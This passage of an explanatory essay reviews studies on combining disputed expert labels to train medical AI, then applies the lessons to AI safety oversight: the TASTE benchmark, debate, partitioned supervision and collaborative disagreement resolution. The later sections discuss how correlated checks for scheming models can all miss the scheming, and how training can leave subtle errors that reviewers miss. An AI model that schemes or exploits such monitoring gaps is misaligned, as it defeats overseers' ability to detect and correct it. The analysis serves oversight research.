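Guidelines also go out of date. Gomes and colleagues scored heart guidelines from 1 to 7 on whether they had a procedure for updating. The average was 1.6, and every European guideline scored 1. Of the 65 questions that Gumus used, 29 came from reviews with a comparable earlier edition, and in 11 of those the main conclusion had changed. Authors may be more likely to update a review when new results have appeared, so this doesn't mean that 11 in 29 older reviews are wrong. But a rubric written from the earlier editions would have rewarded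 some answers that the new ones contradict. GAPS can go out of date in the same way, because it follows only the references in its guideline and misses later studies.

Mutisya and colleagues propose version control, which means recording which edition of a guideline each criterion comes from. When a new edition appears, the developer can find the affected criteria and change them. This is an advantage over a reward model trained on doctors' preferences, where no one can point to the part that came from an outdated belief. But changing the rubric doesn't change a chatbot that has already learned from it, so the developer would have to train the chatbot again.

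## Experiments that train models on disputed labels

A better rule for combining labels doesn't guarantee a better model. Training on thousands of cases can average out some label errors and reproduce others, so developers have to train models and test them. Researchers did this first with small prediction models and image classifiers, and more recently with language models.

### Eleven consultants and sixty patients

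In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) trained 11 models, each on the labels of a different intensive care consultant at a Glasgow hospital. Each doctor labeled the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). The records gave six measurements, such as heart rate, blood pressure and drug doses.

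The researchers then ran the 11 models on 2,600 records from a different intensive care database. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour of a patient's life. The average kappa between pairs of models was only 0.255, and some pairs agreed no more than they would by chance. The models disagreed more about patients who went home or to another ward than about those who died.

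Combining the labels helped only when the researchers chose whose labels to include. A model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants classified 25.4 percent of the outside records correctly. A model trained on the majority label of only those consultants whose labels a model could reproduce well from the six measurements reached 43.8 percent, better than almost every model trained on one consultant. Sylolypavan and colleagues conclude that developers should check how well a model can reproduce each consultant's labels before taking a majority vote, because labels that follow no clear rule make the majority label less reliable.

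The scoring may explain much of the gap, however. It counted an A as a prediction that the patient would leave alive, an E as a prediction of death, and B, C and D as always wrong. A coin toss between the two outcomes would have been right half the time and beaten both models. The scoring also favored consultants who used the ends of the scale. Consultants 2 and 8 were both consistent, but Consultant 2 gave six of the 60 patients an E and Consultant 8 gave only one, which is hardly enough for a model to learn from. In a later test, the researchers averaged five hours of predictions for each patient and counted anything up to C as survival and D or above as death. The selected consultants' majority was then only slightly better than the majority of all the consultants.

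The experiment provides little evidence about seniority because the data were anonymous, so nobody knew which consultants were more senior. The researchers looked for a "super expert" indirectly, by testing whether the models that best reproduced their own consultant's labels also did best on outside records. The correlation was 0.51 in the main test. In the five-hour tests, it was 0.64 under a strict scoring rule and −0.51 under the looser one. These results are largely inconclusive because the sign of the correlation changes with the scoring rule. Consistency is also a poor measure of seniority, since a consultant who always applies one crude rule is easy to imitate. The weak link between consistency and performance on outside records also casts doubt on the researchers' own method, which selects consultants by consistency in the hope of better predictions.

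### Discussion instead of a vote

If most of a panel makes the same mistake, a discussion might correct it, but a vote can't. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) compared voting with discussion in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, using photographs of the retina. Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels, and doctors grade the damage on a five-step scale, from none to the most advanced form. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a grade.

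The shared grades classed 210 photographs as showing at least moderate disease. Individual specialists had identified between 74 and 82 percent of these. They had identified 185, or 88.1 percent, by majority vote, and found the other 25 through discussion. The discussion also led them to remove 10 photographs that the majority had wrongly placed in this group.

The specialists' discussions suggest why. Many disagreements were about tiny bulges in the blood vessels, which are easy to miss, or specks of dust on the lens, which look like disease. If two of three doctors overlook a bulge, the third is outvoted, but in a discussion the third can point it out. The specialists also found that the official definitions left the boundaries between grades unclear, and they agreed on more precise ones. The 25 extra cases probably reflect both the corrected oversights and the agreement on how to apply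 the scale. The psychiatrists who disagreed about how clearly a chatbot should state its limits had no overlooked detail like a bulge to point to, so discussion might only have helped them agree on how to apply their scale.

The comparison strongly favored discussion, because the grades reached through discussion also served as the correct answers. Nobody followed the patients to see whose sight got worse. One specialist's first grades were much closer to the final ones than the other two specialists' grades were (kappa 0.91, against 0.82 and 0.80), either because this specialist was more accurate or because the others deferred. In a later experiment, *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, four panels that settled their disagreements through an online tool reached nearly the same grades as the standard procedure (kappa 0.92 to 0.96), which makes deference less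 worrying. But this version of kappa penalizes small differences only lightly, and panels with similar training could still make the same mistake.

The eye study also offers a rough test of whether specialization helps. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority vote caught 176 of the 210 cases. A majority vote of all six doctors caught 178, fewer than the three specialists alone. Leaving out the general ophthalmologists therefore improved the vote, although the specialists had an advantage because they had also decided the correct answers.

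Krause and colleagues trained their image classifier on about 1.7 million photographs with ordinary labels, because discussing them all would have cost too much. They used grades reached through discussion for only 3,737 further photographs, equal to 0.22 percent of the training set, to choose settings such as image size. The classifier's AUROC, or ranking accuracy, for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 to 0.986. The team had also added training data, enlarged the images and changed the network's design, so the discussed grades can't account for the whole improvement. Since the classifier never trained on discussed grades, the experiment also doesn't show how much they would help as training labels.

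The study does show that discussed grades are valuable for testing. Larger images raised the classifier's AUROC for detecting even mild disease from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the discussed grades, but by only about 0.01 against the majority vote. Larger images make the tiny bulges easier to see, but a classifier that correctly found one the majority had missed would have scored lower against the majority vote. A team that tested only against majority labels might have concluded that larger images weren't worth using. A chatbot developer with little expert time could likewise use it on a small, carefully discussed test set and train on cheaper labels.

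### Language models that learn whom to trust

More recent experiments estimate each annotator's reliability and use it to train a language model. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do both at once. Their method assumes that an annotator with expertise β follows the correct answer a share β of the time and otherwise guesses among the K possible labels:

P(label) = β × P(model gives that label) + (1 − β) / K

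If β is close to zero, the label's probability hardly depends on the model, so the label barely affects training. Training adjusts the model and every β together and doesn't require any known answers. Unlike the signed trust values described earlier, β can't be negative, so the method can ignore an annotator's votes but can't reverse them.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on four sets of real human labels, for personal attacks, toxic comments, the tone of film reviews, and emotions. Each set included test items with trusted answers. The table gives the percentage of these items that the smaller of two models classified correctly when every method received the same labels.

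| Labels | Pooled labels | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| Toxic comments | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| Film reviews | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| Emotions | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

Inferring annotators' reliability clearly worked better than majority voting on personal attacks, and majority voting did worse than pooling on two of the four sets. But the researchers had arranged for annotators to differ widely in accuracy. For personal attacks, they kept only the 150 workers who agreed most with the trusted answers and the 150 who agreed least. The annotators in the first three sets were crowd workers, and qualified doctors probably differ less in accuracy. The emotion labels came from trained raters of similar quality, and inferring reliability made almost no difference on that set.

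The only medical test used three simulated annotators, who answered research questions with yes, no or maybe and were right 90, 10 and 10 percent of the time. The largest model scored 57.7 percent when trained with REALM, 43.9 percent when trained on the annotators' labels without weighting, and 71.3 percent when trained on entirely correct labels.

More surprisingly, REALM scored 76.5 percent on a test of everyday physical reasoning in which two bad annotators outnumbered one good one, close to the 77.8 percent possible with correct labels. With only two possible answers to each question, the bad annotators were wrong 90 percent of the time. The signed trust model learned reversed scores when consistently wrong experts were in the majority, and ordinary training also failed on this test, scoring 26.3 percent.

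The likely reason is that the language model had learned something about the questions before this training began. Its answers would have matched the good annotator's more often, and the method could build on that. This could help a developer when a few experts are right and most are wrong, but only if the model's earlier training favors the few. A model trained on the medical literature of 2008 might well have rated the doctors who recommended compression stockings as reliable and ignored the skeptics.

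The two-answer format also made expertise hard to measure. REALM estimated the good annotator's β at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. Preference data usually have this format too, so a developer could use such estimates to rank experts but shouldn't treat them as accuracy rates.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used preference data with methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They first used Dawid–Skene to estimate each annotator's reliability and the most probable verdict on each pair (A, B or a tie). They then dropped the ties and gave more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed more strongly.

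The researchers tested the procedure on MultiPref, with 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. MultiPref's annotators were real people, some of them experts, but the questions were general and the procedure doesn't use annotators' credentials. The baseline gave every annotator an equal vote. An AI judge compared the trained chatbots' answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, with an adjustment for length.

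The reliability method raised the win rate in all 12 combinations of dataset, chatbot and training method, typically by two to three percentage points. The largest gain was almost 12 points, in a case where the baseline training had made the chatbot worse. On a second, harder benchmark, the method raised the win rate in 10 of the 12 combinations. When the researchers removed parts of the procedure in one of these combinations, they found that estimating reliability mattered more than weighting the pairs. The win rate was 35.6 percent with equal votes, 37.5 percent with reliability estimates alone, and 38.3 percent with both reliability estimates and weighted pairs.

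It is less clear that the method found reliable people on HelpSteer2, because the dataset doesn't identify its annotators. Huang and colleagues instead treated everyone who gave the first label for a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but some of the gain may come from dropping disputed pairs. The share of pairs that counted as ties rose from 12 to 32 percent on HelpSteer2 and from 12 to 29 percent on MultiPref. Dropping those pairs may make a chatbot more pleasant to use in general, but in medicine they could involve the questions where a developer most needs guidance.

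The weighting also does not fix overconfidence. With nine equally reliable doctors and the method's scaling constant set to 1, a pair that splits them 5–4 gets a weight of 0.50, and a pair they all agree on gets 0.88. But the 5–4 pair is still labeled with a single winner, so training still pushes toward a large gap between its two scores, only less strongly.

Another approach weights each comparison instead of each annotator. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, start by trusting every label, then reduce the weight of labels that conflict with the model and reverse those that conflict most strongly. As they deliberately flipped more of a dataset's labels, from 10 to 30 percent, the trained model's win rate did not fall.

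They also prove a limit on what anyone can learn from one label. Suppose a developer knows the true gap d between two answers' scores, and half of all labels have been flipped. The best possible test for whether a particular label is flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). That is 5 percent for a gap of 3, but 44 percent for a gap of 0.22, which represents a 5–4 split. On closely disputed questions, a method like this can barely distinguish a mistaken label from an honest minority opinion. Artificial flips are a much easier test than real disagreement, because the experimenters know that every flipped label is wrong.

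### A reward model built from psychiatry papers

Developers can also build a reward from published research instead of experts' votes. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called ClinMPO. Five psychiatrists wrote a rubric. The language model GPT-5 then turned 4,474 psychiatry articles into multiple-choice questions with explanations, including versions written to illustrate particular criteria. The researchers used the resulting 18,569 scored examples to train a reward model to apply the rubric, so psychiatrists didn't have to judge each answer during training.

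The rubric has five clinical criteria, such as correct diagnosis and suitable treatment, each worth 2 points if the answer meets it. Clarity and organization each add or subtract 1 point. Total scores run from −2 to 12 and depend mostly on clinical content.

Despite its name, the method grades answers with a reward that has no term for the strength of the evidence behind them. A ranking of study types guided the choice of articles, but eligible sources ranged from systematic reviews to reports on single patients. An answer based on a single-patient report can receive as high a reward as one based on a large trial, so the method does not test the proposal to weight rewards by GRADE ratings. Five experts checked a tenth of the examples against the original articles and found 83 percent of that sample acceptable.

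The researchers trained small models of four sizes and tested them on 1,737 psychiatric questions chosen to be hard. At 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), accuracy rose from 24.8 to 30.4 percent, close to the 30.9 percent average of 300 senior medical students. At 8 billion parameters, accuracy reached 32.4 percent.

Much of that improvement came from training on psychiatric questions, regardless of the reward used. The same kind of training with a simpler reward, which only checked whether the final answer was correct, did nearly as well. ClinMPO beat it by about two to three percentage points with the 4-billion-parameter model and one to two with the 8-billion-parameter model. Whether a model answered a question correctly before ClinMPO training also had almost no relation to whether it did afterward. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that training reorganized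 how the models respond, but guessing on very hard questions would produce a similar pattern.

The reward model was much better at judging style than medicine. Three clinicians compared 521 pairs of answers, and the researchers took their majority view as the standard. The table covers only pairs on which both the clinicians and the reward model had a preference.

| What they compared | Pairs with a preference | Reward model agreed |
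|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and completeness | 205 | 71.7% |
| Clarity and concision | 152 | 100% |
| Organization and logic | 72 | 97.2% |

The trained model improved in much the same pattern. Clinicians found its explanations clearer than the original model's on 64 percent of questions and less clear on about 2 percent. They found fewer clinical errors on 49 percent, but more on 22 percent. Giving clinical criteria most of the points doesn't ensure that they have the most influence on training, because the reward model also has to recognize which answer is medically better. A reliable style score can influence training more than a noisy clinical score because it keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

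### Rewards from radiology criteria

A reward can be based on guidelines, which already combine evidence with expert judgment. The American College of Radiology publishes criteria for whether a scan suits a particular patient. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, 2025) used about 1,800 entries from these criteria, covering 30 conditions. In each entry, a panel rates a scan as usually appropriate, possibly appropriate or usually not appropriate, and gives its reasons.

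These ratings summarize evidence, but they also reflect the panels' judgment. Experts review the literature and rate its quality with GRADE, then weigh a scan's diagnostic value against its risks, which requires a judgment about values. The panels don't always reach consensus, and the researchers left out the cases where they hadn't. This gave the model a clearer target but removed the disputes that would have tested the reward. A model trained this way learns what the panels agreed on, but not how close the agreement was.

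The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several rewards and measured macro F1, which averages F1 over the three ratings so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

| Training | Macro F1, familiar conditions | Macro F1, new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the correct rating | 33.5% | 31.0% |
| The same, with study abstracts to read | 45.6% | 40.5% |
| Abstracts, plus a reward for reasons like the panel's | 51.6% | 44.5% |
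| No special training, 405-billion-parameter model | 47.0% | 51.7% |

All the rewards in the table also required a set format. The reward for reasons in the third row applies only if the model's rating is correct, and measures how closely its reasoning resembles the panel's. Of the 18-point gain on conditions in the training data, 12 points came from letting the model read the studies and 6 from rewarding its reasoning, so access to the evidence may matter more than a detailed reward. But on four conditions outside the training data, the much larger model did best, though it had none of this training. The smaller model may have learned the panels' habits on particular topics more than a general way to weigh evidence.

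Another component of the system searched for studies and selected the strongest, using ratings modeled on GRADE. When Tziakouri and Menolascina replaced the panel's references with these selections for the new conditions, macro F1 barely changed, but a version of F1 that gives common ratings more weight fell from 63.3 to 55.0 percent. Grading studies automatically was therefore workable, but it didn't fully replace the panel's reading of the literature.

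### Several routes to the same advice

Two guidelines can recommend the same thing for different reasons. In an example from *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026), English and Brazilian guidelines both recommend a sensitive blood test for heart damage in people with chest pain, but they reach that advice through different steps. A reward that compared a chatbot's reasoning with only the English steps would penalize the chatbot for following the Brazilian ones.

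Their method, GUIDER, compares the chatbot's reasoning with several plausible paths. During training, the model proposes four paths for each case, and paths that cover more of the steps in a guideline's reference path count for more. The chatbot's own reasoning earns a bonus for resembling these paths, but only if its final answer is correct. That condition is necessary because a chatbot can follow a guideline's steps and still give the wrong answer about the patient.

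Most of the training cases were about cancer. The table shows a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on held-out cases. An AI judge did the scoring where the benchmark required one.

| Training | Accuracy | Adherence to guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Imitating correct answers and one path per case | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then rewards for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
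| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Teaching the model a single line of reasoning made it follow guidelines much more closely but lowered its accuracy by 14 points, while GUIDER improved both adherence and accuracy. These results support keeping alternative lines of reasoning in the training signal when experts agree on the answer, much as pooled labels preserve alternative answers.

The method doesn't settle disputes about the answer itself, because every training case has one correct answer and the bonus depends on matching it. American guidelines give different advice for a 47-year-old woman who asks about mammograms, so a developer would have to choose one before the reward could work. Bhatt and Zitnik also acknowledge that advice can be outdated and that guidelines come mainly from rich countries. Measuring similarity by shared words is another weakness, because two doctors can describe the same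 step in different terms.

### Comparing the rules on the same labels

None of these experiments compares vote counting, expert weighting and evidence grading on the same labels. REALM comes closest to comparing the first two, since it tests pooled labels, majority votes and inferred reliability, but its real annotators were not doctors and it didn't grade evidence. The experiments with research papers and guidelines don't test what the same model would have learned from a vote of individual doctors.

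A direct comparison of the rules would require many doctors' judgments on the same questions, a record of each doctor's experience, and a grade for the evidence available at the time. Later trials would supply the correct answers. Researchers could train one reward model on each rule's labels and see which model more often favored the treatment that the trials found better. They would have to include practices that trials confirmed as well as ones they overturned, because any rule that tends to go against current practice would score well on a test made up only of reversals.

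Such a study would also have to be large. On the earlier panel of nine doctors with unequal accuracy, the best possible weights improved on a simple majority by only 1.4 percentage points, and the two rules would choose different answers on about 5 percent of questions. Researchers would need about 2,200 questions with known answers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement at the 5 percent significance level. That is more than five times the 396 reversals in the largest collection described earlier. A comparison between votes and evidence grades could use fewer questions if the two conflicted more often.

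## Overseeing AI when no answer can be checked

A trial, rather than a vote, showed that compression stockings don't help stroke patients. Medicine keeps producing such answers because patients recover or die, laboratories report on biopsies, and trials occasionally overturn practices that almost every doctor accepted. The answers can take decades, but they eventually show which experts were right and which rule for settling their disagreements works best.

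Much of AI oversight has no such check. Suppose a company wants to know whether its next model would behave well if it ran important computer systems without supervision. The company can't safely test this by giving the model control of those systems. It can ask nine AI safety researchers, and it may train a reward model on their judgments so that AI agents can do some of the safety research. If the nine split 5–4, the company has the same choice of rules as the developer of a medical chatbot, but it may never learn whether it chose well.

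### What each rule loses

A majority vote works well if most experts are usually right and their errors are independent, but the votes alone don't show whether either condition holds. A developer could check by comparing the experts' votes with some known answers. Without known answers, adding more experts of the same kind wouldn't help.

Weighting experts by accuracy requires a record of right and wrong answers, so it can't be done when no answer can be checked. A developer might weight them by seniority instead, since that needs no such record. But researchers learned that years in practice are a poor guide to doctors' accuracy by comparing their judgments with outcomes. In a field without outcomes, seniority could be just as poor a guide and nobody would find out.

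A developer can still infer each researcher's reliability, but the estimate may only measure agreement with the consensus. Suppose six of the nine researchers learned the same false assumption and give the wrong answer 90 percent of the time, while the other three are right 90 percent of the time. The majority is then wrong on 91 percent of questions. The Dawid–Skene method, which starts from the majority vote, would reverse the true accuracies, rating the six at about 90 percent and the other three at about 10 percent. This is the same sign ambiguity as before, and a few known answers would resolve it.

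Evidence grading needs studies, and the most important questions may have only indirect ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can directly measure how an advanced AI would behave in situations where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or weaker models deliberately given a flaw. GRADE would mark down most of this evidence for indirectness. Grading could still limit confidence by capping the soft label, for example at the 0.6 suggested earlier, but the panel would have to decide which answer gets the 0.6.

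### Ten researchers and 92 pairs

*TASTE*, a benchmark from August 2026, shows how much experts disagree on such questions. In it, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote 135 proposals from 45 prompts, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

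Before the discussions, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same prompt, a researcher from the other pair shared that preference 53 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. After the discussions, the figure was 49 percent. It reached 68 percent only for preferences in which the researcher reported strong confidence, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Discussion may have helped confident researchers correct their mistakes, but it did not increase agreement between the two pairs overall.

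Baig and colleagues used an AI model to sort the discussion transcripts by why the researchers disagreed. The last column of the table is an interpretation of what might settle each kind of disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading it |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Clearer writing |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the prompt | 5% | Clearer instructions |
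| One didn't know about earlier work | 9% | Sharing that work |
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% | An experiment, if anyone can run it |
| Different views of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | A decision about priorities |
| Other | 19% | Unclear |

The first four causes account for 37 percent of the disagreements, and careful reading and conversation could remove most of those. Disagreements that come from different expectations are the most like a medical dispute that a trial could settle. Disagreements about importance are partly about values, so finding out which researcher is more accurate wouldn't resolve them.

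To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. This left 166 pairs, which they cut to 92 by limiting how often any proposal could appear. They treated the researcher's preference as the correct answer for each pair. Scores from researchers in the other discussion pair matched these answers an estimated 77 percent of the time, though that estimate often combines one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 proposal pairs where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83 percent.

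The best of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time. The others scored too close to 50 percent to distinguish from guessing, and the lowest got about 41 percent. Even the 60 percent may be partly luck, because if all 19 models had guessed, the best would typically have scored between 57 and 60 percent on a test this small. But Fable 5's score also rose with reasoning effort, from 48 percent at the lowest setting to 60 percent at the highest, and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats, so Fable 5 may have some real ability to predict these researchers' preferences.

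Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human figure comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. But the researchers had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal.

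### What a score against disputed labels shows

A score of 60 percent shows that Fable 5 often fails to predict what these researchers prefer. Whether its judgment is also worse than theirs depends on how often the researchers are right.

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and all the researchers are equally accurate and err independently. Two researchers who are each right 87 percent of the time would then agree 77 percent of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would match only 87 percent of the labels, and a model that matched 60 percent of them would be right about 64 percent of the time. But two researchers who are each right only 13 percent of the time would also agree 77 percent of the time, and the same model would then be right about 36 percent of the time. If the researchers share mistakes, their agreement is even weaker evidence of their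 accuracy.

It is hard to believe that a whole field is wrong in 87 percent of cases, but easier to believe that it is wrong that often about one type of question. A profession can be right about most things and still have one bad theory, as the throat surgeons probably did about infected tonsils. The filters in TASTE would not remove such a theory, because they select confident judgments and large differences in score, and people who share a theory can be confident and agree with each other.

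Models can also lose points by applying a different scoring rule from the researchers. The instructions told both groups not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt, but the models paid attention to the prompt anyway, especially when both proposals responded to the same one. Fable 5 matched 69 percent of labels on the 74 pairs that came from different prompts. If its overall 60 percent comes from the same runs, it matched only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Across the models, removing the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. This part of the gap therefore reflects a disagreement about the scoring rules more than poor judgment of research.

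A higher score might not mean better judgment either. Baig and colleagues gave some models examples of the researchers' preferences, and only some of those models scored higher as a result. The models' explanations suggest they often looked for shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A reward model trained on such preferences could learn the same shortcuts and pass them on to the agents it scores.

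*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) judges research proposals against a whole field's later work instead of relying on a small panel. The models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. This test measures how well a model predicts what a research community will do. That is useful for some purposes, but it can reward a model for repeating the community's mistakes, as a similar test in the 1920s would have done by rewarding proposals for more work on tonsillectomy.

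Models do much better when experiments can be used to score their work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts with less than half the computing, although the margin of error was wide. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy, that existing benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

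One explanation for the contrast is that current models are good at research with quick feedback and poor at judging ideas in advance. Another is that the TASTE labels are a poor guide to which ideas are good. Both are probably partly true. Finding out how much each one explains would require carrying out many of the proposed projects, and people would still have to judge how important the results were.

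### When people have to judge each step

Developers have designed methods to help people judge AI outputs they can't check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner, on the theory that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. Task decomposition splits a large question into many small ones that people can answer. Both methods still need a person to judge soundly, either who won the debate or how to answer each small question.

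Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research contains many tasks for which people can't reliably judge answers. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even though they can't easily define what a bus looks like. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about tasks on which people's judgment is systematically wrong, so that asking more people doesn't correct it.

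One such task is deciding how much several pieces of evidence prove together. Suppose a company runs three checks for scheming, meaning that a model secretly pursues a goal of its own. Each check misses a scheming model 10 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the checks fail independently, all three miss a scheming model once in 1,000 times. But suppose they all rely on the same assumption about how models store their goals, and every check fails if that assumption is false. If there is a 5 percent chance that it is false, each check can still have an overall miss rate of 10 percent, but all three now miss a scheming model about 5 percent of the time, 50 times as often.

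If the company initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that its model was scheming, three clean results would reduce that to about 1 in 4,000 if the checks were independent and about 1 in 80 with the shared assumption. The mistake lies in how the company combined the results. Breaking the problem into parts doesn't reveal it, because every statement about a single check is true, and someone still has to judge how much the checks have in common. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate and existing forms of task decomposition have no good solution to this problem.

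They also expect AI research to contain errors that are harder to find than human ones, partly because training rewards work that reviewers approve of. Suppose an untrained agent makes 100 errors, 80 obvious and 20 subtle. Reviewers who catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones will catch 74. If training then eliminates those 74, 26 remain, of which 18 are subtle, and the same reviewers would catch only about 9 of them. The work has far fewer errors, but a clean review is now much weaker evidence that it is correct.

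In most sciences, later work eventually corrects such errors. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, which nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Safety researchers may not get that chance if the first clear sign of an error is a dangerous model already in use. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest for failures that have no mild form, and weaker for problems such as sycophancy, which researchers can already observe and measure in current models.

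They think developers can either train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over, or find better ways for people to supervise the hard tasks. Two recent methods take the second approach.

### Asking specialists only what is wrong

Some answers are hard to check because the question covers more fields than any one person knows. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) observe that a specialist can often rule out one answer without knowing the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's chest pain doesn't come from the heart without knowing what causes it.

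The method needs questions with K possible answers and one specialist for each answer. The developer sends each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who says whether the answer in their own field is correct. The developer learns the correct answer only if the specialist says yes, because a no rules out just one option. With four possible causes of chest pain, about a quarter of the questions get a full answer.

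A developer can use the ruled-out options to estimate how often an AI is right. Let A be the AI's accuracy and q the share of questions on which it avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. When the AI is right, it always avoids that option. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the K − 1 wrong options, and each was equally likely to be the one ruled out. So

q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1)

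and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If each question has four options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 90 percent of the time, we can estimate its accuracy as 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent, without knowing the correct answer to any question.

Each rejection provides less information than a full answer. Yin and colleagues show that matching the precision of n full answers takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. For an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, 100 full answers are worth 386 rejections with four options and about 1,240 with ten. The two kinds of label can be combined. Asking one specialist about each of 400 four-option questions would give about 100 full answers and 300 rejections. Using only the full answers, we could estimate the AI's accuracy to within 9 percentage points, and adding the rejections would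 narrow that to about 7.

In tests on standard benchmarks and on medical and financial questions, the method estimated models' accuracy without the full answer key. Yin and colleagues also used the estimate as the score in an automated search for better AI agents, and the agents improved.

Choosing specialists at random ensures that each wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. But the method also assumes that the list contains the right answer and that specialists know their own fields, and random choice can't ensure either. Suppose there are four options and specialists wrongly reject a correct answer from their own field 20 percent of the time. About 6 percent of rejections are then false. An AI that is right 90 percent of the time would appear to be right 74 percent of the time, and one that is right 60 percent of the time would appear to be right 51 percent. The better AI's accuracy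 is underestimated by more because it picks the wrongly rejected answers more often. The false rejections would not lower the measured accuracy of an AI that makes the same mistakes as the specialists.

The method is a good alternative to seniority weighting for questions that span several fields, because each specialist's judgment counts only for the part they know. It does little to resolve a dispute within one field. If there are only two answers, ruling out A is the same as choosing B, so the 5–4 split remains. Many safety questions also lack a short list of answers that each belong to a different specialty.

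### Having models resolve their own disagreements

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the incentives in debate, where a debater has to defend an assigned answer even after seeing that it is wrong. Instead, two AI consultants who start with different answers try to find the right one together, and a weaker judge makes the final decision.

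In each round, the consultants first identify the crux, the premise or reasoning step on which they differ. Each then reconsiders how likely the two answers are in light of the other's argument, and keeps its answer or switches to the other. Finally, each writes a new argument. The process stops when they agree or reach the maximum number of rounds.

Suppose that one of the two answers is correct. The consultants can agree on it, agree on the wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, or remain divided. The judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer. If q is the chance that the judge picks correctly between two competing arguments, then

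judge's accuracy ≈ P(agree on the right answer) + q × P(remain divided)

In a debate the consultants always remain divided, so the judge's accuracy is q, the probability of picking the better argument. Suppose that without a debate, the consultants agree on the right answer to 45 out of 100 questions, agree on the wrong answer to 20 and remain divided on 35. A judge who accepts the agreed answers and can only guess on the rest would be right on 62.5 percent of the questions, compared with 50 percent in a debate. But a judge who can pick the better argument 80 percent of the time would be right on 73 percent, compared with 80 percent in a debate.

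If a judge who is right with probability q compares arguments equally well in debate and collaboration, collaboration does better than debate when the ratio of right agreements to wrong ones exceeds q/(1 − q). With a judge who guesses, right agreements need only outnumber wrong ones, but with a judge who is right 80 percent of the time, there must be more than four right agreements for every wrong one. This is why Jiang and colleagues' proof that collaboration does at least as well as debate applies only to weak judges and requires consultants whose confidence roughly matches their accuracy.

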